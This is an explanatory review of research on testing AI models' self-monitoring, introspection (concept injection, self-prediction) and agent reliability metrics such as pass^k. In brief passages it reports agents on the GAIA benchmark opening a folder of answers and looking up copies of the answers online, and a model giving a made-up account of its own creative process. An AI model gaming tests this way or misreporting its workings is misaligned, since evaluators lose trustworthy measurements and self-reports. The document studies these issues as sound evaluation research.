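A model that withdraws 50% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones has a delta of 40 percentage points. A model that withdraws all of its answers or none of them has a delta of 0.

Cacioli ran the battery on 20 models. Eight withdrew wrong answers considerably more often than right ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest average delta, at 39.4 points. Five models, four of them from Google's Gemini family, kept at least 95% of their answers whether right or wrong. DeepSeek R1 withdrew between 91% and 99% of its answers, even on tasks where all its answers were right. Moving Cacioli's thresholds for these groups by 5 points reclassifies about half of the models. He gave each item only once, so the study doesn't show how stable the profiles are.

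Accuracy and withdraw delta look unrelated, with a correlation of 0.16, which is a good reason to measure both. Cacioli describes the two rankings as largely inverted, but an inversion would need a strongly negative correlation. Some models did rank very differently on the two measures, such as GLM-5 (first in accuracy, ninth in delta) and Claude Haiku 4.5 (thirteenth in accuracy, second in delta).

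In the sixth task, a model chooses whether to answer directly, ask for a hint or decline. A right answer earns full credit if given directly and half credit after a hint, while declining earns a quarter. Sonnet 4.6 answered directly on 98.6% of the items, which Cacioli cites as a case of monitoring without regulation. The scoring suggests a simpler explanation, because even a hint that guaranteed a right answer would raise the model's expected score only when its own chance of success was below 50%. Since Sonnet answered almost every item directly, its score of 0.91 means it was right on about nine in ten. There can have been few items on which a hint would have raised its expected score, so harder items would test the claim better.

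The keep-or-withdraw probe has the opposite problem, because Cacioli's sample items don't reward either choice. With nothing to gain by withdrawing an answer, a model may keep them all. Cacioli reads this pattern as consistent with a model that monitors its accuracy but doesn't use that information to decide what to withdraw, though it fits a model that doesn't monitor its accuracy just as well.

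### Does self-knowledge change what an agent does?

MIRROR measures AI models' self-knowledge, from single questions to the decisions they make as agents. Wang tested 16 models from 8 laboratories at four levels: confidence in single answers, transfer of self-knowledge between subjects, predictions about combined tasks, and use of self-knowledge in action.

At the first level, models answered 5,000 questions in eight domains, such as arithmetic, spatial reasoning and social reasoning. Wang measured their confidence in five ways, by letting them bet on an answer, skip the question, choose between a hard and an easy one, or call on a tool, and by counting words that express doubt in their free answers. If all five methods measure the same self-knowledge, they should agree on which questions are hard for a given model. In the eight models with enough data, the average correlation between methods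 ranged from −0.06 to 0.36. Results from one method are therefore a poor guide to results from another.

The betting results also need careful interpretation. A model bets between 1 and 10 points and wins or loses that amount, so its best bet is 10 if it has a better than even chance of being right and 1 otherwise. A model that is 60% sure should therefore bet 10, not 6. Wang acknowledges that the rule doesn't reward models for revealing their true confidence, but still treats the bets as probabilities. The average Brier score was 0.315, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always giving a probability of 0.5. This may be partly because models bet well, rather than because they monitor themselves poorly.

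Wang also uses a measure called the MIRROR gap, which is the absolute difference between a model's accuracy when it has to bet and its accuracy when it answers freely. Because this gap was always positive, Wang reports that every model was overconfident. But the gap can't be negative, and it doesn't involve confidence.

At the second level, Wang checked whether models were more confident on tasks that implicitly relied on their stronger domains. Across 11 models, confidence was almost unrelated to domain strength, with average correlations between 0.02 and 0.18.

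At the third level, models made predictions about tasks that combine two domains. In the larger of Wang's two main versions, with 112 tasks, every model's average confidence was above 0.73, while its accuracy was below 0.54. This is the benchmark's strongest evidence of poor monitoring, and it avoids the problem with the bets because the models stated their confidence directly.

The fourth level includes the test that matters most for agents. Wang set 597 tasks, each with two parts from different domains, and let the agent do a part itself, use a tool or defer it. The score is the confident failure rate, which is the share of parts in a model's weaker domains that it did alone and got wrong. There were four conditions:

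1. The agent received no information about its own accuracy. The rate was 0.600.
2. It received its own scores from the first level. The rate was 0.605, so there was no improvement.
3. It received the scores with an instruction to act on them. The rate fell to 0.514.
4. An external program used the scores to take work in the weaker domains away from the agent. The rate fell to 0.143.

Wang concludes that the way to make agents safer is through external constraints rather than better self-knowledge. The comparison between the first two conditions is informative, because telling the agents where they were weak didn't change what they did. The last drop is much less informative, because the score counts only failures in the weaker domains and the program removes the agent's chance to fail there. Most of the drop therefore follows from the design. Failed calls to the models also left 28% of the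 task parts without results, and counting these as wrong reduces the improvement from about 73% to about 56%. Some of the answer keys may be wrong too.

A fairer test of the program is whether it took away the parts that agents would have got wrong. Across 11 models, agents in the first condition were right on 36% of the parts they did alone. With the program in place, they did about half as many parts alone and were right on 46% of them. So the domain scores are somewhat predictive of where an agent will fail.

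Whether handing over work gets more of it done depends on who takes over. Wang found that the people and tools that took over were right 50.2% of the time, which raises the share of parts completed correctly from 37% to 47%. But if they were equally accurate on the rest of the work, handing over everything would have given 50%. By Ackerman's standard for teams, the program then did no better than the stronger member working alone. The program might still be worth using, because handing over less work costs less.

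### Revising an answer alone and under pressure

A system that doubts its answer can revise it instead of declining to answer. *MEDLEY-BENCH* (Abtahi, Karbalaie and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 models on 130 cases from fields such as medical diagnosis and code review. A model first works alone and gives its confidence in five claims. In a private revision, it sees its analysis again with a checklist for identifying its least certain claim, the best argument against its most certain claim, and any contradictions. In a social revision, it sees its original analysis, the opinions of eight other models, and a summary of the majority view.

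Separating the two revisions is useful because a model that changes its mind after hearing others might have done so anyway on a second look. The separation is imperfect because the social version, as Abtahi and colleagues describe it, omits the checklist, which has a large effect. In one check, five models revised an average of 37% of their claims after a general request to review the analysis and 96% after the checklist. A model that changes nearly everything when prompted isn't picking out its weak claims, so a high revision rate is poor evidence of monitoring.

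For the social revision, Abtahi and colleagues had three other models judge whether the majority was right about each claim. A model gets credit for moving towards a majority that is right and for resisting one that is wrong. This is a sensible way to tell open-mindedness from compliance, but 100 of the 130 cases were designed to have no single right answer. For those cases, the calibration measures compare a model's confidence with the agreement among a pool of 28 other models, so a model can improve its score by being more confident where the pool agrees more.

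A follow-up with 11 models is easier to interpret. On the 30 cases with known answers, Abtahi and colleagues reversed the figures in the summary of majority opinion and left the individual arguments unchanged. If a model relies on the arguments, its score should barely change. Claude Haiku 4.5's score changed by 0.2 points and Mistral Small 3.1's by 11.6.

The published scores don't support the paper's main claim, that larger models get better at evaluating reasoning but not at controlling their own. Across GPT-4.1 Nano, GPT-4.1 Mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, the evaluation score rises steadily from 46.3 to 67.5, and the control score from 62.1 to 82.3. In the Gemma family, control rises from 9.8 in the smallest model to 80.1 in the 27-billion-parameter one, though it drops to 69.7 in the newer Gemma 4. Both scores come from other models' ratings of what a model wrote, and a single factor accounts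 for 80% of the variation between models in those ratings. The scores may therefore mostly reflect how well a model argues in writing.

### Why a system doesn't act on its doubts

Suppose the online shop's agent almost never hands a customer to a human, even in runs that it goes on to fail. It may have no useful signal that it is failing. It may have the signal but follow an instruction, or a habit from training, to answer regardless. Or it may have the signal and permission to hand over, but not use the signal to decide when to do so. Only the third is a lack of control in the strict sense. Each problem needs a different fix, and the tester can tell them apart by adding test conditions.

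| Explanation | Condition to add | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak signal | Apply a fixed cut-off to the system's own confidence | The cut-off catches errors no better than random selection |
| Instruction or habit of answering | Say that declining is allowed and state the reward for each outcome | The system now declines, mostly where it is wrong |
| Missing control | Add a reliable warning before each likely error and keep the stated rewards | The system answers despite the warnings |

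Pairing a model with a perfect teammate is another way to expose a habit of answering rather than delegating. If the teammate is always right, delegating is the best choice on every question, so the model doesn't need to judge its own confidence. Ackerman found that some models were still very reluctant to delegate when the teammate's record was 100%, and he thinks this explains much of GPT-5's poor result.

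The interim report on the games similarly separates a badly placed threshold from a weak signal. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too often, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated too rarely. The pattern was much the same without a teammate, so these models weren't simply misjudging their partner. Grok 3's decisions still followed its actual knowledge on all four question sets, which the number of points gained would not have shown on its own.

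Wang's conclusion that agents lack control rather than monitoring is harder to defend. The instruction in the third condition lowered the failure rate, so the agents failed partly because nobody had told them to use their scores. Wang also tried the fixed cut-off, and handing over the 48.4% of task parts in which a model was least confident reduced confident failures by 49.8%. Handing over the same share at random would reduce them by about 48.4%. The models' confidence therefore contained almost no information about which parts they would get wrong, so even an agent with perfect control would have had little to act on.

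MIRROR doesn't test agents with warnings about individual answers. An agent can learn from a domain score that it is often wrong about spatial problems, but not whether it is wrong about this one, so it could reasonably go ahead. A tester could add such warnings by marking some answers as likely errors, with most of the marks correct, and running the same tasks with the marks shuffled for comparison. An agent that hands over the marked answers in both versions can act on a signal, and its earlier failures came from not having one. If it ignores accurate marks even when the rewards clearly favour handing over, better confidence estimates won't help, and the scaffold will have to decide when to hand over.

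## Testing whether self-reports depend on internal states

A tester can check a model's stated confidence against an answer key, but most other self-reports are harder to check. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The description listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and included reading the poem aloud several times, which Gemini could not do. Its training text includes many people's accounts of how they write, and Comșa and Shanahan think Gemini was most likely imitating such accounts.

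A model can describe itself correctly without examining its internal states. For example, a model that calls itself a transformer-based language model is right, but it could have learned to say so in training, as Lindsey (2026) points out in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The prompt can also reveal the answer. A test therefore has to show that the report changes with the internal state and that the prompt's text alone wouldn't have been enough to produce it.

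### Two verdicts on one temperature report

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks less probable tokens more often. Users can change it with every request, so a model can't learn the current value from its training.

Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and correctly answered "low", because the sentence was simple and factual. At 1.5, it wrote about hordes stampeding across flood plains for love and correctly answered "high".

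Comșa and Shanahan count these reports as introspection under their "lightweight" definition, which requires a report to describe an internal state accurately and a causal process to link the state to the report. Here the temperature affected the sentence, and the model inferred the temperature from the sentence. They chose the examples to illustrate the definition and didn't measure how often such reports are right.

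Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that this definition is too weak. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly say whether he has a fever, but so could anyone else who saw the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, which means that introspection must give more reliable information about internal states than any process a third party could use with the same amount of computation or less.

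They repeated the temperature test with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 21 settings from 0 to 2. Some prompts asked for a "factual" sentence and others for a "crazy" one. The models nearly always reported a low temperature after a factual sentence and a high one after a crazy sentence, whatever the real setting. In another experiment, other models judged the temperature from the prompt and the finished sentence. The model that had written the sentence did no better than the other models, and none did better than chance.

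The two definitions therefore classify Gemini's elephant sentences differently, because the report was accurate but any reader could have made the same inference. The reports in Song and colleagues' experiments were inaccurate and would fail under either definition. Song and colleagues' definition is more useful to a benchmark builder, because a self-report that is no better than an outsider's guess adds no information that an outsider couldn't provide.

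The benchmark's builder still has to decide what information the outside observer may use. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) defines strict privileged access by comparison with an observer who sees only the model's input and output texts. This observer must be unable to recover the reported quantity reliably, while the model can because its internal states encode it. Song and colleagues allow the observer any method that takes little enough computation, which could include reading the activations, so a report can pass one test and fail the other.

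### Predicting its own behaviour

Cross-prediction uses another model as the outsider. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, compared how well Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o could predict Llama's behaviour:

1. They gave Llama a large set of prompts and recorded a property of each response, such as its second character or whether the number it gave was even.
2. They trained Llama to predict these properties from questions that described a prompt and asked what its response would be like.
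3. They trained GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions, again with Llama's behaviour as the right answer.
4. They asked both models about Llama's responses to prompts from datasets that neither had trained on.

Asking for a property of its response prevents a model from ignoring the question and answering the prompt inside it. The models also had to reply without written reasoning, because otherwise they could have written out a full response and read the property from it.

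Llama predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted Llama's, although GPT-4o is generally more capable. The predictions weren't very accurate in absolute terms. Before training, GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour correctly 32.6% of the time, about as well as a rule that always gives the most common answer. Training raised this to 49.4%.

Binder and colleagues also checked whether a model trained to predict its own behaviour had merely memorised a description of itself. They changed the model's behaviour with further training that included no questions about itself, and its predictions shifted with the new behaviour. However, models struggled to predict long outputs such as stories, and training in self-prediction didn't help them with related tasks, such as coordinating with copies of themselves.

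The model probably uses self-simulation, working out internally what it would answer and then identifying the relevant property of that answer. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept that this gives the model privileged access, because an outsider can't run the same simulation from the prompt. But they argue that it doesn't require the model to represent its own processing, because finding the second character of an answer is the same kind of work whether the answer is the model's own or someone else's.

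One model may also predict another well simply because the two tend to respond alike. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for the similarity between models' internal predictions and found no evidence of introspection about language. Without this control, a tester might compare a model with a very different one and mistakenly treat the second model's poor predictions of the first as evidence that the first has self-knowledge.

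Singh and colleagues consider an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices, for example between apartments or refrigerators, for 100 imaginary people. Each person's preferences came from five random weights, which the models never saw. The models' reports of these weights correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their choices. Without the training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the models couldn't have worked out the answers from common sense. But training may have stored the weights as facts about the model, and an outsider who saw enough choices could estimate them too.

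*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) tested self-prediction without special training. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items across four tasks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Scores of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Word prediction | Predict a particular word, from the first to the tenth, of its own response | 38–60% |
| Ethical dilemmas | Predict the choice it would make after reasoning | 54–70% |
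| Prompt reconstruction | Tell which of five similar questions produced its response | 36–61% |
| Heads Up | Guess a secret word from clues that it wrote in another conversation | 91–99% |

On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). If there were no real advantage, a difference this large would arise about 2% of the time. This is weaker evidence than Binder and colleagues' result because the other models had no training on the target model's behaviour. Another model given a few hundred examples of the target's writing might predict its behaviour equally well. The average of several other models is also easier to beat than the best one.

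The dilemmas need a different control. Naphade and colleagues had a model reason through each dilemma ten times to establish its usual choice. They then had the model either predict that choice or answer the dilemma directly, both without reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions matched its reasoned choices more closely than its direct answers did, which Naphade and colleagues interpret as evidence that it has access to its own future behaviour.

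Their analysis of another model, Qwen3-32B, suggests an alternative explanation. Asking for a prediction spread the model's attention over more of the text, and they conjecture that this led it to analyze the dilemma more carefully. If so, the model may have been solving the dilemma better rather than using knowledge of itself. A tester could check this by also asking it to predict what a careful person would choose. If those predictions are as close to its reasoned choices as its predictions about itself are, the improvement has little to do with self-knowledge.

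### Reporting an injected concept

In cross-prediction, the reference record is the model's later behaviour. Concept injection instead creates a known internal state and tests whether the model reports it. Lindsey's procedure has five steps:

1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "bread", and record its activations just before it answers. Subtract the average activations for other words, which leaves a pattern specific to "bread".
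2. In a new conversation, tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought, and add the "bread" pattern at one layer of the network while it reads the question and answers.
4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, reports an injection, names the concept, and reports the injection before mentioning the word.
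5. Run the same conversation without an injection to measure false alarms.

The order in step 4 matters because a model can also notice something odd in its own output. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, and only then reported an injection, when a reader could also have noticed the out-of-place word.

At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. Weak injections often had no noticeable effect, while very strong ones made the model ramble about the concept or produce garbled text. Because testers choose the best layer and strength after trying many, they should measure the success rate at that setting on new concepts. The production models Lindsey tested gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about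 3%, which is far below the 20% success rate.

Lindsey then tested simpler explanations:

- **The pattern might make any "yes" more likely.** He injected the same patterns during unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and it didn't answer "yes" more often.
- **The model might report an injection just to have a reason to mention the word.** He told it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still detected 18% of injections in 50 trials.
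- **Any large disturbance might work.** Random patterns had to be much stronger to have any effect, and even then the model reported them in only 9 of 100 trials.

Results from another prompt show why the model should have to name the injected concept. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 answers suggested that the model had recognised the concept.

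The false-alarm rate also depends on training after pretraining. Some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often reported injections that hadn't happened. Models that had only been pretrained also had fairly high false-alarm rates, and none named the injected concepts more often than it raised false alarms.

Lindsey also tested whether a model would use this information without being asked to examine itself. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Opus 4.1's answer and asked whether the model had meant to write it. The model called it an accident. When he also injected the "bread" pattern into the activations from before that answer, the model accepted the word as intended. The visible text was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the activations. But the injection might have made "bread" fit the earlier conversation without giving the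 model any record of an intention.

### Replications and what an observer could read

Other researchers have since found the basic effect in open-weight models. Vogel reproduced it in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in 2025. *Latent Introspection* (2026) also reproduces it in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with the injection limited to the first turn of the conversation. Because the injection ends before the model answers, it can't directly influence the answer.

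Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested whether a Qwen model and a Llama model could detect and identify injected concepts, using 821 concepts. The models detected a substantial share of the injections and gave no false alarms, but only 30 Qwen trials and 50 Llama trials had no injection, so the true false-alarm rates could be as high as about 10% and 6%. The models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, frequently "apple", so detection and identification need separate scores.

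How readily a model reports an injection also affects its score. *Latent Introspection* cites an experiment in which suppressing the activity associated with refusing requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A low detection rate can therefore reflect a bias against answering "yes" as well as a weak signal. Training for the task can raise detection further. Singh and colleagues cite a Qwen model that detected 95.5% of injections with no false alarms after training, but this shows what a model can learn rather than what it could already do.

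Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, measured how easily an outsider could get the information a model was asked to report from its activations. They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, altered the activations for one, and asked the model which one. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes activations as input, to answer the same question. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time.

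The probe was right 99.1% of the time and the model 89.6%. At an early checkpoint, after 8.4 billion tokens of training, the probe already scored 98.3% while the model still performed at chance. Before any training, the probe scored 37.2%. An injection thus leaves a trace that is easy to find even in an untrained network, so success at this task needn't mean that the model can report on other parts of its processing.

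These results also distinguish the two versions of privileged access. The text is the same whichever sentence the researchers alter, so an observer who sees only the text has to guess. The model therefore passes Aoki and colleagues' test. It fails Song and colleagues' test if the computation used to train the probe doesn't count, because the probe is more accurate than the model and needs only the activations at layer 24 of 64.

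The model's accuracy also varied with the injection layer. It fell to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0, with the same relative strength. A poor score at one layer is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do the task at all.

### Detecting an injection or anything odd

When a test has only injected and untouched trials, the reports "somebody altered my activations" and "something here is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues separated the two claims by adding trials in which they altered the prompt but not the activations. The prompt began by telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to relate everything to it. A model that specifically detects injections shouldn't report one on these trials.

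In one version, the models could either report an injection or report nothing. For three of the models, the table gives the share of trials on which each reported an injection.

| Model | Untouched | Injected | Altered prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

The last column shows that Gemma reports an injection more than four times as often when there is only a strange prompt as when there is an actual injection. Without that column, its result would look like a modest version of Lindsey's. However, these models had no way to report an altered prompt, so "injection" may have been the closest answer available to them.

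Singh and colleagues therefore ran another version in which the models could also choose "prompt manipulation". With one wording of the instructions, Llama 3.1 70B correctly identified 40.2% of real injections but labelled 37.6% of them prompt manipulations. It also reported an injection on 17.3% of altered prompts and 11.7% of untouched trials. Singh and colleagues count this as a failure, and the model can't reliably tell the causes apart. Still, it reported injections more than twice as often when they were real, so it may have had a weak signal of them. Results varied widely between concepts, and other models and wordings showed less evidence of such a signal.

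Gemma also flagged the altered prompts far more often than the injections, which suggests that the prompts were more disruptive. A fairer test would adjust the two manipulations until they were about equally noticeable. Singh and colleagues didn't test Claude, because researchers outside Anthropic can't alter its activations, so Lindsey's main result still needs this control. *Latent Introspection* also leaves open whether the signal it reports would distinguish an injection from an altered prompt.

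*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an argument for the injection test. A pattern for "bread" has no direct connection to the idea of having received an injection, so it can't directly make the model report one. Some mechanism in the network has to turn the disturbance into that report. A model's detection of an injection is therefore more informative than its saying "bread" when asked what it is thinking about, but the mechanism could still be a general detector of odd activity.

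For introspection in the strong sense, Singh and colleagues also require second-order computation, meaning that the model must represent something about its own representations. A program that printed "my activations were altered" whenever activity exceeded a threshold could detect injections reliably without representing anything about its own representations. They acknowledge that passing their three-way test wouldn't meet this condition. Lindsey also requires the model to register its state internally before reporting it, but accepts that his experiments give only indirect evidence of this.

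### Learning to report or steer an activation

In human neurofeedback, a person might watch a circle that grows or shrinks with a measure of their brain activity, and try to make the circle larger without knowing what the measure is. Ji-An and colleagues adapted this idea to language models in 2025, with one task for reporting internal activity and another for controlling it.

In the reporting task, Ji-An and colleagues measured a model's activations along one direction while it read sentences about everyday actions, some of them morally wrong. They labelled each sentence 1 or 0 according to the measurement. The model then saw labelled examples and had to predict the label of a new sentence. Because the labels came from the model's activations, the researchers took success as evidence that the model could access those activations.

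Singh and colleagues tested whether the labels could be predicted from the sentences alone. They trained a classifier on the model's word embeddings, before any layer had processed the words in context. For labels based on the directions in which activity varied most, this classifier matched or beat Llama 3.1 8B and 70B when given the same number of examples. Ji-An and colleagues had also used directions that separated moral from immoral actions. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before finding the direction, so that it no longer matched the meaning of the sentences, the models did little better than always choosing the more common label. The original success no longer counts as evidence that the models can access their internal states, although the failure with shuffled labels doesn't prove that they can't, since an arbitrary direction may just be hard to learn.

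Singh and colleagues found the same problem in work by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, where models predicted how strongly their activations favoured a fact they had learned or a false claim in the prompt. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did as well as the models or better. On one measure, it was right 57% of the time, compared with 48% for Gemma 3 27B. The names alone therefore predict the labels fairly well, but the comparison doesn't show which is the better learner, because the classifier had 450 examples to learn from and the model only 30.

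The steering task has a similar weakness. Ji-An and colleagues asked a model to write a sentence that imitated label 1 and checked whether its activity moved in the right direction. As Aoki and colleagues point out, if all the label-1 examples describe kind actions, the model can succeed by writing about another kind action. Lindsey keeps the written sentence fixed and tells the model to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing it. Activity for that word increased, and by more than when he told the model not to think about it. But the instruction names the target, so an outsider who read the instruction would know it too.

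Aoki and colleagues removed both clues:

1. They told the model to maximise a score while giving the same fixed sentence as its entire response on every turn.
2. They used a probe to estimate from the activations how positive the sentence was. In other runs, the probe estimated moral acceptability or truth.
3. They turned the estimate into a score from 0 to 100 and showed it to the model without explaining it.
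4. They repeated this for 50 turns with each sentence.
5. They compared runs that rewarded a higher estimate with runs that rewarded a lower one, and with runs that gave random scores.

Aoki and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen3 8B and 32B. They mainly compared rewarding higher estimates with rewarding lower ones at the final turn. The difference was statistically significant and in the expected direction in 45 of 120 settings, but every effect was small. More than half of the significant results came from the sentiment data, and the positivity estimate tended to rise even when the scores were random. They conclude that the models didn't show reliable control.

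Even the 45 positive settings don't establish control, because the scores are part of the text. A run of high scores might make the conversation more positive and shift the sentiment estimate without any steering. The random scores don't rule this out, since their average differs from that of the other conditions. A yoked control, as in Wu and Xiao's experiment with small networks, would be better. The tester would give a model the same sentence as in another run and replay that run's scores. If the model's activations shift just as much, it isn't learning from the connection between its activations and its scores.

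The negative result is also limited because the probes were only 73.1% accurate on average, which made the feedback noisy. In addition, a model might be able to control some activity without working out what raises the score.

### Controls for a new test

Suppose a tester runs 100 trials with injected concepts, 100 with untouched activations and 100 with altered prompts. Whenever the model reports an injection, it must pick the concept from a list of ten that the tester uses equally often. A model that always picks the same concept, such as "apple", would then be right 10% of the time. The counts below are invented.

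| Trials out of 100 | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected: reports an injection | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Untouched: reports an injection | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Altered prompt: reports an injection | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Injected: reports an injection and picks the right concept | 17 | 2 | 2 |

The 20 detections in the top row don't show by themselves that a model can detect injections. Model B reports an injection on a fifth of the trials in every condition, so its reports carry no information about whether one occurred. Model C has no false alarms on untouched trials and would pass a test without altered prompts, but it reports an injection as often after an altered prompt as after a real injection. It names the correct concept twice, which is what guessing would produce. Only model A's results are evidence that a model can detect injections in particular and has information about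 what they contain.

This comparison works only if the altered prompts are about as odd as the injections. The tester can adjust both on a separate set of trials until they change the model's answers to a neutral question by similar amounts. The model should also have the option of answering that somebody altered the prompt. Untouched trials should use the same wording as injected ones, and there should be plenty of them. Zero false alarms in 300 untouched trials would put the true false-alarm rate below about 1%.

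The outside observer should have the same evidence as the model. In cross-prediction, the observer should get as many examples of the target's behaviour as the target received in training, and the target should have to outscore the best observer. In concept injection, an observer who sees only the prompt can't distinguish injected trials from untouched ones, because they look identical. To test whether self-reports can replace direct inspection of the network, the tester should also train a probe and compare its accuracy and the resources it needs with those of the model's self-reports.

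Model A might still be responding to unusually strong activity, like the program with a threshold. Singh and colleagues suggest separating the cue from what it stands for. Here the cue is strength, and it stands for an added concept. The tester could strengthen the model's existing activity without adding a concept, and add a concept while keeping the overall strength the same. If Model A reports an injection in the first case but not the second, it is detecting the strength of the activity.

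## Repeating the task and changing its wording, tools and surroundings

A stability test leaves the agent alone and gives it the same job many times, first under identical conditions and then with one thing changed. The tester works through five steps:

1. Set a baseline with the standard version of the task.
2. Repeat the task under identical conditions.
3. Reword the request.
4. Change the format of the tools and data.
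5. Make some of the tools fail.

The tester repeats the identical task before changing anything, because an agent that fails a reworded request might also have failed the original on a second attempt. At every step, the tester has to show that the task is still the same and still possible. Otherwise the agent may be failing a different task or an impossible one.

### Setting the baseline and repeating it

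The tester first fixes and records the model version, the scaffold, the instructions, the tools and the starting data. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) argues that evidence of reliability may no longer hold once the configuration changes. The tester therefore has to retest whatever a new prompt, model or tool affects.

Next, the tester checks each task by running a script that carries out the correct actions. If the script passes, the task is solvable and the scoring accepts a correct solution. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier reviewers had found errors in the other 24.

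The agent also mustn't be able to look up the answer. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the online dashboard for the same study, describes this problem in GAIA, a set of questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The answers were in a folder that the agent could open, and the agent often went straight to a website with a copy of them. The researchers removed the answers from the folder and blocked the common sites that hosted them.

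An ambiguous instruction can make a stable agent look erratic. If a request allows two reasonable results but the scoring accepts only one, the agent passes or fails depending on which it happens to choose. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues tested this in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026), using OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks. When they rewrote the instructions to spell out what the scoring required, the share of tasks that GPT-5 completed in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. The share rose less, to 55.7%, when they kept the original instructions and allowed up to five retries, telling the agent only that its attempt had failed.

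Before each identical repeat, the tester restores the starting data, deletes files and memories left over from the last run, and checks the restored environment against a saved copy. Some of the remaining variation may still come from outside the agent. In tau-bench, for example, the simulated customer may word its messages differently each time.

The agent's model can also give different outputs at a temperature of 0, because of rounding differences and changes in the load on the company's servers. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to 0 wherever they could. Reasoning models don't let users choose the temperature, so repeated runs of those models may also differ because of ordinary random sampling.

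### Scoring the repeats

Yao and colleagues used a measure called pass^k for tau-bench. It is the probability that k attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If an agent makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed, the estimate is:

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. An agent that succeeds in 4 of 5 attempts has a pass^3 of 4/10, or 0.4, on that task.

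The similarly named pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits jobs where somebody can pick out the best attempt, but it can greatly overstate how dependable an agent is. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested GPT-5 in a scaffold called Agent S3 and found a pass@10 of about 78% and a pass^10 of about 36%.

For outcome consistency, let p be the share of attempts at a task that succeed:

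outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, and 0 if the attempts split evenly. Pass^5 and outcome consistency both separate the two agents that average 50%:

| | Agent A: solves the same half of the tasks every time | Agent B: has an even chance on every task |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 50% | 50% |
| pass^5 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
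| True outcome consistency | 1 | 0 |

Agent B's pass^5 is 0.5^5, or about 0.03. With only five attempts per task, its measured consistency would average about 0.2, because small samples make an agent look more consistent than it is.

A task scores 0.36 if one of its five attempts has a different result from the others. An agent would therefore score about 0.70 if just over half of its tasks came out the same way every time and the rest had one differing result each. A preprint of the Princeton study used a formula that gave a task 0 unless every attempt had the same result, so its values are too low to compare with the current ones.

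High consistency doesn't make an agent useful, since an agent that fails every task has an outcome consistency of 1. The least accurate agent on the Princeton tracker completes 16.7% of its tasks, yet its outcome consistency of 0.80 is higher than that of ten of the other 14 agents. The owner of the online shop would use pass^k to judge how much work the agent can do unsupervised, and outcome consistency to judge whether it fails on the same requests each time.

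Trajectory consistency compares the steps an agent took. Rabanser and colleagues measure it in two ways, averaging over all pairs of attempts at a task. One compares the mix of actions, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. The other compares the order of actions:

order consistency = 1 − (edits needed to turn one sequence into the other / length of the longer sequence)

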